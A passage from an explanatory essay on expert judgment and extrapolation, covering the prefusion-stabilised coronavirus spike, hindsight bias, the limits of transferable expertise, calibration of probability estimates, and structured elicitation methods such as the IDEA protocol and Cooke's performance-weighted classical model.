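Pallesen, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, found a way to keep the spike from springing open in the virus that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease. They replaced two neighboring amino acids with proline at the bend that straightens when the spike opens. Proline is too stiff to straighten, so the altered spike kept its first shape. Cells produced over 50 times as much of it, and it gave mice better antibodies. The same change worked in the spikes of two other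 coronaviruses, including the one that causes SARS.

When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, researchers could locate the corresponding two amino acids in its spike. The MERS virus was not an especially close relative, and its spike shares only about a third of its amino acids with the new one. Substituting the two prolines would work if the new spike had the same kind of bend and sprang open in the same way, which researchers could check by making the protein and looking at it. By mid-February, Wrapp, Wang and colleagues had done so with an electron microscope (*Cryo-EM structure of the 2019-nCoV spike in the prefusion conformation*, 2020). The two prolines held the spike in its first shape.

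They also tested whether antibodies against SARS would bind to the new virus's spike, and none of the three they tried bound appreciably. The SARS virus is a much closer relative of the new virus than MERS is, and its spike shares about three-quarters of its amino acids with the new one. Someone judging by overall similarity would have expected the SARS antibodies to work on the new spike more readily than the prolines from MERS.

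There were reasons for caution here too. Some experimental SARS vaccines had made laboratory animals sicker when they later caught the virus, and a stable spike did not rule that out. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, or one made from messenger RNA. The developers tested the vaccines on animals and then on tens of thousands of people, rather than extrapolating on these points. By the end of 2020, large trials had found the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines, which both use the two prolines, about 94 and 95 percent effective against symptomatic Covid-19.

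The prolines did what the MERS work predicted, but those trials are weaker evidence for the extrapolation than the microscope images, because a vaccine's effectiveness also depends on many other things. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used an unmodified spike and also worked, though less well. CureVac's vaccine included the prolines and was only about 48 percent effective, perhaps because of its low dose, its different RNA and the new variants then in circulation.

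### What separated the success from the failures

Unlike the experts in the failed cases, the vaccine researchers tested the assumption they were carrying over on the target case before anyone's safety depended on it. The experts in the failed cases weren't obviously less able, and their source cases weren't less well studied. Scrapie had a record of two hundred years, far longer than the three years of work on MERS spikes.

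| Case | Assumption carried over | Direct check on the target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian sheep | Caesium stays locked in the soil | Repeated tests of grass and lambs | Weeks |
| BSE | The agent cannot infect people | None that was ethical, apart from watching for human cases | Years |
| Columbia | Foam does not break through the wing | Pictures of the wing in orbit | Days |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Two prolines hold the spike's shape | Electron microscopy of the new spike | Weeks |

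The vaccine researchers were partly lucky in the question they had to answer. A laboratory can examine a protein's shape in weeks, while BSE can incubate in people for a decade or more, so Southwood's working party could not have copied their method. But in Cumbria and at NASA a fairly quick check was available, and officials announced or accepted a conclusion without waiting for it.

A small, specific claim is also easier to check than a broad one. The claim that two amino acids will stop a bend from straightening can be wrong in only a few ways. The prediction of a safe return depended on where the foam had struck, how deep it had gone, how hot the structure would become and how much damage the wing could bear, and the engineers had extrapolated at nearly every step.

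### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The warnings in these stories stand out because we know the outcomes. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, and the Gurkhas 21 percent. Readers of the same description who were told that the British had won put the British chance at 57 percent, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkhas' chance at 38 percent.

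Hindsight also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When students later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. The ecologists who told Wynne afterwards that they had known about the peat may well have been right, but hindsight could have distorted their memories too. Barber's paper is better evidence because he published it 22 years before the accident.

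Reading old documents doesn't entirely remove hindsight, because the reader still picks out the sentences that later mattered. When Columbia's managers met on January 21, they discussed the shuttle's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before they came to the foam. If the water separator had caused a disaster, the foam would now look like the distraction. During the investigation, one investigator told FlightGlobal about the Crater analysis, "Obviously it was wrong, but that is hindsight." The government asked Lord Phillips to judge the response to BSE by the state of knowledge at the time, which is the right standard but hard to apply.

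Collections of cases also mislead because people write about extrapolations that ended in disaster, or occasionally in triumph. We can't infer how often extrapolation fails from three failures out of four, because that proportion reflects which cases became famous.

The same problem affects any lesson about warning signs. Imagine 1,000 extrapolations, of which 50 fail badly. Suppose someone raised a serious doubt about 45 of the 50 failures and 285 of the 950 successes. A historian who studied only the failures would find an ignored warning in 90 percent of them and might conclude that the experts had been reckless. But only 45 of the 330 doubted extrapolations failed, or about 14 percent, so an official who rejected every extrapolation that someone doubted would usually be rejecting a correct one. Still, fewer than 1 percent of the undoubted extrapolations failed, so in this example a doubt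 is enough to justify a check that takes little time or money.

These numbers are invented, and in most fields nobody has collected real ones. Case studies can show how an extrapolation fails and suggest what to check. But estimating how often a given weakness leads to failure requires a sample that was chosen before anyone knew the outcomes and that includes unremarkable successes.

### What the officials could have done

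None of this excuses the three failures, because in each one officials could have acted better on what they knew. In Cumbria they could have promised to lift the ban when lambs tested below the limit, instead of naming a date. They could also have tested their forecast almost at once. A lamb that stops taking in caesium loses about a third of what it has in a week, so repeated readings from the same animals would soon have shown whether levels were falling as predicted. The readings were noisy. One farmer saw 13 or 14 sheep fail a test, but only three of them failed an immediate retest. Testing a few hundred lambs would have been enough to average out the noise. Officials could also easily have asked the farmers about grazing.

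With BSE, the sensible course was to act as though the estimate might be wrong, and the government partly did. On the working party's advice, it set up a unit in 1990 to watch for unusual cases of CJD, and that unit discovered the new form of the disease. The working party also advised keeping certain organs out of baby food, but not out of food for adults. But the government could have imposed its broader ban on organs some months earlier and made sure slaughterhouses obeyed it. Ministers could have repeated Southwood's caveat whenever they cited his conclusion. All these steps were reasonable even for someone who thought the risk was small.

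Columbia's managers had the easiest option, which was to approve engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. Military satellites or telescopes might have provided them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests and, as Spaceflight Now reported, at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. A manager who thought Crater was probably conservative could still have said yes, since the pictures would have cost very little. According to the board's transcript, Ham told the January 21 meeting that the foam strike didn't matter much while Columbia was in orbit because the team could do little about it. The board later found that NASA might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew, though this would have been difficult and dangerous, and possible only if NASA had learned of the damage within the first week or so. When Ham spoke,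 on the sixth day of the flight, engineers were still only planning to work out what could be done.

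## When expert skill fails to carry over, and whether experts notice

Columbia's engineers knew that the foam strike lay outside their test data but still expected a safe return. Psychologists have spent decades studying when skill gained on one kind of problem works on another, and whether experts can tell when it doesn't.

### Two traditions of research on experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. They expected each commander to compare two options. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recall that the commanders usually thought of only one, which was all they needed. A commander recognized the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out, changing the plan if something seemed likely to go wrong. Other researchers in this tradition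 studied nurses who cared for newborns and could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but interviews about particular babies brought out the signs they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl helped him make sense of this. Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better in almost every case. In a later review of 136 comparisons,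 the formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

Inconsistency explains part of this. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg estimated how much weight each of 29 clinicians gave to the scores on a personality test, and built a formula for each clinician using those weights. The formula nearly always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician it was based on. It used no information the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

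The two traditions also judged experts by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identified experts by their reputation among peers and compared them with less able practitioners, while Kahneman's colleagues compared experts with the best available formula. A clinician can easily be better than a novice and worse than a formula, so both groups could be right about the same person. For someone who has to rely on an expert's estimate, reputation is the weaker test. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise.

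Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for their disagreements and found few. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor indicator of whether those conditions hold. They still differed, mostly in temperament. When an organization resists replacing judgment with a formula, Kahneman tends to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt the formula.

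### Regularity and feedback

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already traced much of the dispute over expert competence to which experts researchers had studied. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who predict human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had mostly studied people in fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable. He listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants among the good performers, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good with unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

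Weather forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for developing skill, because the atmosphere is regular enough to model and they find out the next day what happened. Since 1965 the US National Weather Service has also issued its rain forecasts as probabilities, which gives its forecasters constant practice at estimating their uncertainty. A forecaster who has said "70 percent" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. Even so, Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at predicting ordinary rain and temperature than hail.

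People who judge rare disasters have almost none of these advantages. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, considers an engineer who says that a piece of safety software will probably fail less than once in a billion hours. To trust this as expert intuition, we would have to believe the engineer had seen several similar products that demonstrably failed that rarely. A thousand such products running day and night would have about one failure between them in 114 years, so nobody has that experience. Strigini adds that an engineer who says a system will *not* be reliable enough is easier to believe, because the engineer may well have seen projects fail in that way. He also expects experts to be fairly good at finding flaws of a kind they have met before, but it is harder for them to judge that a fault tree is complete.

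Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was usually right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them himself. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give a milder example of a busy waiter who gives worse service to people he expects to tip poorly, and then gets poor tips. People may also ignore good feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than anyone else, perhaps because nothing in their job depended on it.

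The two conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Kahneman and Klein judge long-range political forecasting impossible largely because experts have failed at it, and they admit that this failure was not obvious beforehand. Someone facing a new hazard can't wait for such a result, but they can ask an expert how many judgments of this kind the expert has made and how many of the outcomes the expert has seen. If the answer to either question is none, the regularity of the environment matters little.

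### How narrow skill can be

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the board from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 of about 25 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. With the pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters do better on real positions because they recognize familiar groups of pieces, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 of them, and not because they have better memories in general. The experiment had only three players, but later experiments with many more also found that masters lose most of their advantage on random boards. They keep a small advantage, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

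In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne reviews the wider research on whether skills carry over and reports that they do so fairly well when the new task closely resembles the old one. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. Boys who had heard an explanation of this needed fewer shots when the experimenters changed the depth.

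Skills carry over less well between tasks that are less alike. In a 1980 experiment, people read how a general captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Most people didn't see the connection until someone told them the first story would help. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling snacks in the street got similar sums wrong on paper.

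Sometimes a skill carries over only in part. Ballantyne describes a study in which historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians of other subjects did better than the students but worse than specialists in American history. Experts who move to a neighboring problem probably usually know more than a layperson but less than a specialist, and they may sound as sure as the specialist.

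People can be skilled at some tasks in their job and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. They also mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. The firefighters may have years of experience with buildings, but not with buildings in that state.

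Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the largest test of specialist knowledge in forecasting. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living from commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over nearly twenty years, they estimated more than 80,000 probabilities on questions inside and outside their specialties. Specialists were no more accurate about their own region or subject than experts in other areas. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time. Experts who explained the world through a single big idea did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field.

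This more likely shows that the specialists had little forecasting skill to carry over than that political expertise carries over well. Forecasting was hard for them to learn because they waited years for each answer and could usually find a reason why they had nearly been right. The outsiders in the study were also experts on politics, rather than people from distant fields such as chemistry or surgery. A moderate amount of knowledge did help, since Tetlock's experts beat a group of undergraduates who had read short briefings, but further specialization added little.

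Kahneman and Klein's word "impossible" is also too strong if it applies to shorter periods. In forecasting tournaments that Tetlock and others ran from 2011, the best participants, whom they called superforecasters, got regular scores and were far more accurate than chance on political questions that mostly resolved within a year.

### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgment in a field where one lacks the competence to judge well. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless work.

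Pauling was clearly outside his field, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to see because many questions belong to several fields at once. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires evidence from paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these fields who knows the others matter but lacks their evidence or skills has a reason to be less confident. By this standard, nearly every risk assessment involves some trespassing, including the forecast for the Cumbrian sheep.

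He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, as with astrology, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, but then it is strange that informed people still disagree. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over, but research on transfer makes this doubtful unless the trespasser has a record of success in the new field. For example, if a classical pianist claims to play jazz without having studied it, we should ask for a demonstration.

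Ballantyne objects to experts who hold confident opinions on another field's questions, but not to those who investigate them. He even writes, "I suspect we must trespass to answer most important questions." That addresses the obvious objection that new problems don't belong to any established field, so someone has to trespass or nobody will assess them. The economics writer Noah Smith takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stay within their own fields, which isn't quite the argument. But Smith's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* also asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That's a fair question, because a profession can claim a subject without being any good at it, as several on Shanteau's list seem to do.

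Ballantyne's remedy is to bring in someone from the other field. For example, in 1980 a physicist, Luis Alvarez, proposed with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists that an asteroid had caused the dinosaurs' extinction. They had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in the layer of clay from that time. A physicist alone would probably not have known which clay to test. Ballantyne also allows an expert to make a conditional claim, such as "if the biologists are right about the dose, the risk is about one in a thousand." This is often the most useful form in a risk assessment, because the reader can see whose knowledge the answer depends on.

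Whether trespassers notice what they are doing is less certain. Ballantyne relies on a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they would need to recognize that they lack it. The paper is a weak basis for predictions about Nobel laureates, because its evidence came from students taking tests of logic, grammar and humor, and because chance produces part of the low scorers' apparent overconfidence. The lowest scorers on any test include some who were merely unlucky, and whose opinion of themselves then looks too high.

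Klein reports that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and that structural engineers know when to call a chemical engineer. He and Kahneman suggest that people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Analysts and therapists get good feedback on their short-term judgments but hardly any on their long-term ones, so short-term success can make them overconfident about long-term judgments. An expert may also recognize the limit and carry on anyway, as Columbia's engineers did.

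### Calibration

Researchers can measure whether people know how much they know. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call people calibrated if, in the long run, 80 percent of the statements they give an 80 percent probability are true, and likewise for every other probability. People are overconfident if only 70 percent of those statements are true, and underconfident if 95 percent are.

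An expert can estimate a quantity, such as a cost or a failure rate, by giving a range and the probability that it contains the true value. A calibrated expert's 90 percent intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. An overconfident expert's intervals are too narrow.

No single miss proves anything, but a handful of intervals can already be informative. Suppose an expert gives ten 90 percent intervals on unrelated questions. If the expert is calibrated, the chance that six or fewer contain the true value is

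Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 6, which is about 1.3%

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten. Six hits or fewer are therefore good evidence of overconfidence. An expert whose intervals really hold only half the time will do that badly in 83 percent of such tests. Milder overconfidence is harder to catch. If the intervals hold 80 percent of the time, the expert will score seven or more in 88 percent of tests and look acceptable.

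The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption with a 90 percent chance of being right, and that all the intervals hold if it is right and all fail if it is wrong. Each interval still has the 90 percent chance the expert claimed, but the chance of six or fewer hits rises to 10 percent, almost eight times what it was before. Forecasts about a single pandemic or about progress in AI often depend on a shared assumption in this way. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that experts who learn each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent.

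Calibration is also different from knowledge. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Another says "90 percent" on a quarter of the days and "10 percent" on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09.

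### How well calibrated experts are

In experiments, most people are overconfident, especially when they feel nearly certain. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were correct 73 percent of the time, though those odds imply 99 percent. At odds of a million to 1 or more, 90 percent were correct, which would justify odds of only 9 to 1. Most participants were willing to bet on the odds they gave, and they lost those bets.

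People also set their intervals too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. Across many groups and subjects, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside people's 98 percent intervals, when only 2 percent should have. Slovic and colleagues point out that the Reactor Safety Study set its error bounds with the same procedure, which may be one reason the Lewis panel found them too narrow.

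Slovic and colleagues also describe a 1976 study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened about once in 128 tries. But they were all judging the same embankment, and unusual clay would have misled all of them, so the result is closer to one error than to seven independent ones.

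The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed the same year, with worse consequences. A congressional committee blamed the engineers' certainty that they had solved the problems that came up during construction. About 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, but engineers did not usually calculate a new dam's probability of failure.

Even physicists, who can measure things far more carefully than most experts, have been overconfident. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with later, better ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1929 Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,796 kilometers per second, give or take 4. In 1941 he changed this to 299,776, with the same margin. The modern value, 299,792.458, is within the margin of his first figure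 but differs from the second by about four times the margin. The error bars accounted well for random scatter, which physicists can calculate from repeated measurements, but poorly for unnoticed flaws in the apparatus or method, which they have to estimate by judgment.

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four figures for the end of the year, such as the number of deaths from Covid-19. For each figure, they also asked for a range that had a 75 percent chance of containing the true value. Calibrated experts would have captured three of the four figures on average, but these experts captured 1.8. Most had underestimated the pandemic, which made them likely to miss on several questions at once. Laypeople did worse, even those who were good with numbers.

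That last result is welcome because earlier evidence that experts judge risks better than other people was thin. Wright and colleagues found only nine studies that compared the two, and these did little to show that the experts were more accurate.

Some experts are very well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, studied four Denver forecasters averaging 26 years' experience. Two of them gave 50 and 75 percent intervals for the day's high and low temperatures. Over 132 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual temperature 45.5 and 73.5 percent of the time, and chance could easily explain the small shortfalls. A follow-up, Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported reliable probabilities for rain as well. Wright and colleagues list other good results for bridge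 players and for forecasts of horse races and interest rates. In most of these activities, the outcome is known soon and is hard to dispute.

| Who judged | Stated chance that the interval holds | Share that held |
|---|---|---|
| Two Denver forecasters, temperature | 50% | 45.5% |
| The same two forecasters | 75% | 73.5% |
| Experts on Covid-19, April 2020 | 75% | 45% |
| Seven engineers, one embankment | 50% | 0% |
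| Many groups, many quantities | 98% | 50–80% |

### What reduces overconfidence

The form of the question affects calibration. The other two forecasters in Denver did the task in reverse, estimating how likely the temperature was to fall inside intervals with a fixed width of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit. Their probabilities were considerably too high. Only two forecasters used each method, and one of the second pair tended to guess too low, so the method may not be the whole explanation. Wright and colleagues report a clearer comparison, in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

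Explaining the problem to people helps a little. Slovic and colleagues gave one group a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration and urged them to be careful. The participants chose extreme odds less often, but when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were still right only 83 percent of the time.

Practice with feedback works better. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each and showed them their results after each session. They improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of results, so a three-session course worked about as well. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had needed no training on some tasks. Kadane and Lichtenstein later suggested that efforts to train people in calibration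 might be misplaced.

People can also look for reasons why they might be wrong. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people who wrote down a reason against their chosen answer became somewhat better calibrated, while those who wrote down a reason in its favor did not. Klein's "premortem" applies this idea to teams. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and read their reasons out in turn, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein both like the method, partly because it makes doubts respectable in an organization that has already committed to a plan. In the research they cite, people thought of more criticisms when they took failure as certain. Those extra criticisms help teams find missing branches in a fault tree, but the research doesn't show that the teams' probabilities become more accurate.

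When experts remain overconfident, others can correct for it. If an expert's 90 percent intervals have contained the true value 60 percent of the time over many questions, a reader can treat the next one as a 60 percent interval. Some formal methods also give better-calibrated experts more weight. But the record has to come from questions whose answers can be checked, such as tomorrow's temperature or last year's failure rates. Applying that record to a disaster that has never happened assumes that calibration carries over between the two kinds of question, and in the training experiments it often didn't.

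## Methods for eliciting and combining expert judgments

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgments. Organizations use it when they need an estimate before anyone can measure the answer. One such procedure helped guide decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during the volcanic eruption of 1995 to 2018, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). A procedure can prevent some mistakes, such as experts unknowingly answering slightly different questions, but it can't supply knowledge that no expert has.

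### From question to estimate

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The method grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. Researchers have since used it in other fields, and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* applied it to AI with 33 participants.

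In the guide's example, organizers asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would find on average per two-minute tow at Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The question has to specify the place, date, units and counting method, because experts who interpret it differently will seem to disagree about the facts. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, since reputation and experience are poor predictors of who will answer well.

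In the investigation step, each participant researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the range contains the truth. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little to either side. The organizers then rescale every range to the same confidence level, usually 80 or 90 percent. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest value and *C* the stated confidence, the new lower limit at 80 percent is

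*B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80/*C*

and the upper limit follows in the same way. Someone who guesses 0.3 starfish, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6 and 60 percent confidence, gets a rescaled range of about 0.03 to 0.7.

Participants then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, but does not push for agreement. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organizers average the low values, the best guesses and the high values separately.

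In the starfish example, all but one participant guessed 0.5 or less in the first round, but the remaining answer was so large that the average best guess was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the 0.14 that the survey found. The remaining error could still have mattered, because Australian marine scientists treat 0.22 per tow as the beginning of an outbreak. The panel's average was above that threshold, while the survey result was below it.

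Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report the full study in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Fifty-eight people in eight groups completed both rounds, and the researchers could check answers to 13 of the 14 questions against later measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. In the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80 percent ranges contained the true value 77 percent of the time, up from 69 percent in the first round.

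The benefit of discussion is less clear. When individuals changed a best guess, they typically improved it two-thirds of the time, but when a group average changed, it improved only about half the time. There was no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion. The study gives good evidence for asking several people and some evidence for letting them catch their own misunderstandings.

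Hemming and colleagues cite two cautions from a 2014 paper by the engineer Granger Morgan on the use and abuse of elicitation. First, elicitation should address questions of fact, not of value. Experts may be able to estimate how many people a dam failure would kill, but they can't use that expertise to determine how many deaths are acceptable. The report should also show each expert's answer next to the combined one. If half a panel puts a risk at 1 percent and the other half at 49 percent, the average is 25 percent, which none of them believes, and a reader who sees only the average won't know there is a disagreement to investigate.

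### Independent and shared errors

Averaging experts' estimates reduces error because errors in opposite directions cancel. If *n* experts make independent errors of typical size *s*, with no common tendency to go too high or too low, their average has a typical error of *s*/√*n*. With sixteen such experts, the average has a quarter of one expert's typical error.

Experts' errors are seldom independent, because they went to the same universities and read the same papers. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average is

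*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average of sixteen experts' estimates still has 73 percent of the typical error of one expert, and the average of a million has 71 percent. Averaging the estimates of two experts with independent errors would do as well as averaging the million.

Extrapolation can easily produce this kind of dependence. Suppose the British government had surveyed a hundred scientists about BSE in 1989, and all of them had reasoned from scrapie. They would probably have agreed closely, and their average would have been about as wrong as any one of them. Experts who use the same fault tree likewise leave out the same branches, and averaging their answers won't restore the missing ones. People can then mistake the experts' agreement for confirmation. Burgman's *Risk and expert judgment* lists common data sources and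 lack of independence among the reasons why groups fail.

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues pooled the judgments of all 58 participants and found that this large group did no better than the average group of five to nine. If individual errors had been independent and of ordinary size, going from 7 people to 58 should have cut the group's error by about two-thirds. Shared errors would explain why it didn't, though a few extreme answers could have had the same effect.

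It makes sense to recruit experts who start from different source cases, and to ask each of them which case they are using. Ten experts who rely on the same two source cases may provide little more than two independent opinions. In the first round of the IDEA protocol, panelists answer privately so that they don't influence one another, but this can't undo the effect of a textbook they have all read. Discussion may then show everyone a branch missing from their models, or it may persuade everyone of the same bad argument.

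### Weighting experts by their test results

A simple average gives the worst expert as much influence as the best. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed an alternative that he calls the classical model. Experts answer the real questions and about ten test questions from their own field, for which the organizers know the answers or will soon learn them. The organizers score the experts on the test questions and give more weight to those who did well.

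Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the scoring. For each quantity an expert might give three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These values divide the possibilities into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. The organizers first calculate

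2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the share of answers that should fall in a range, *s* is the share that did, and the sum runs over the four ranges. A perfect fit gives zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, which the organizers look up in a standard statistical distribution (chi-square, here with three degrees of freedom).

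The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range wide enough to include everyone's answers. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's intervals. The score doesn't depend on the true values, so an expert can raise it just by giving narrower intervals. Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

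Suppose three engineers judge whether the highest flood of the next decade will overtop a levee. All the figures here are invented. They first answer ten test questions about past floods on similar rivers. For expert A, one true value falls in the lowest range, four in the next, five in the next and none in the highest. The calculation is

2 × 10 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) ≈ 1.50

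which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The table shows the results for all three.

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of overtopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 59% | 10% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 41% | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 90% |

Expert C gave the narrowest intervals, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. The combined estimate of the chance of overtopping is 40 percent with equal weights but about 14 percent with performance weights, because C's estimate then counts for very little. In practice, the method usually also excludes experts whose calibration scores fall below a set minimum.

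The weights of A and B are much less secure than C's exclusion. If one of B's two highest misses had fallen just inside the interval, B's calibration score would have been 0.83 and B's weight 64 percent, well ahead of A's, though the combined estimate would have moved only to 17 percent. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but he defends the number because such differences are common. Colson and Cooke support this in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, where they report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

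### Performance weights against equal weights

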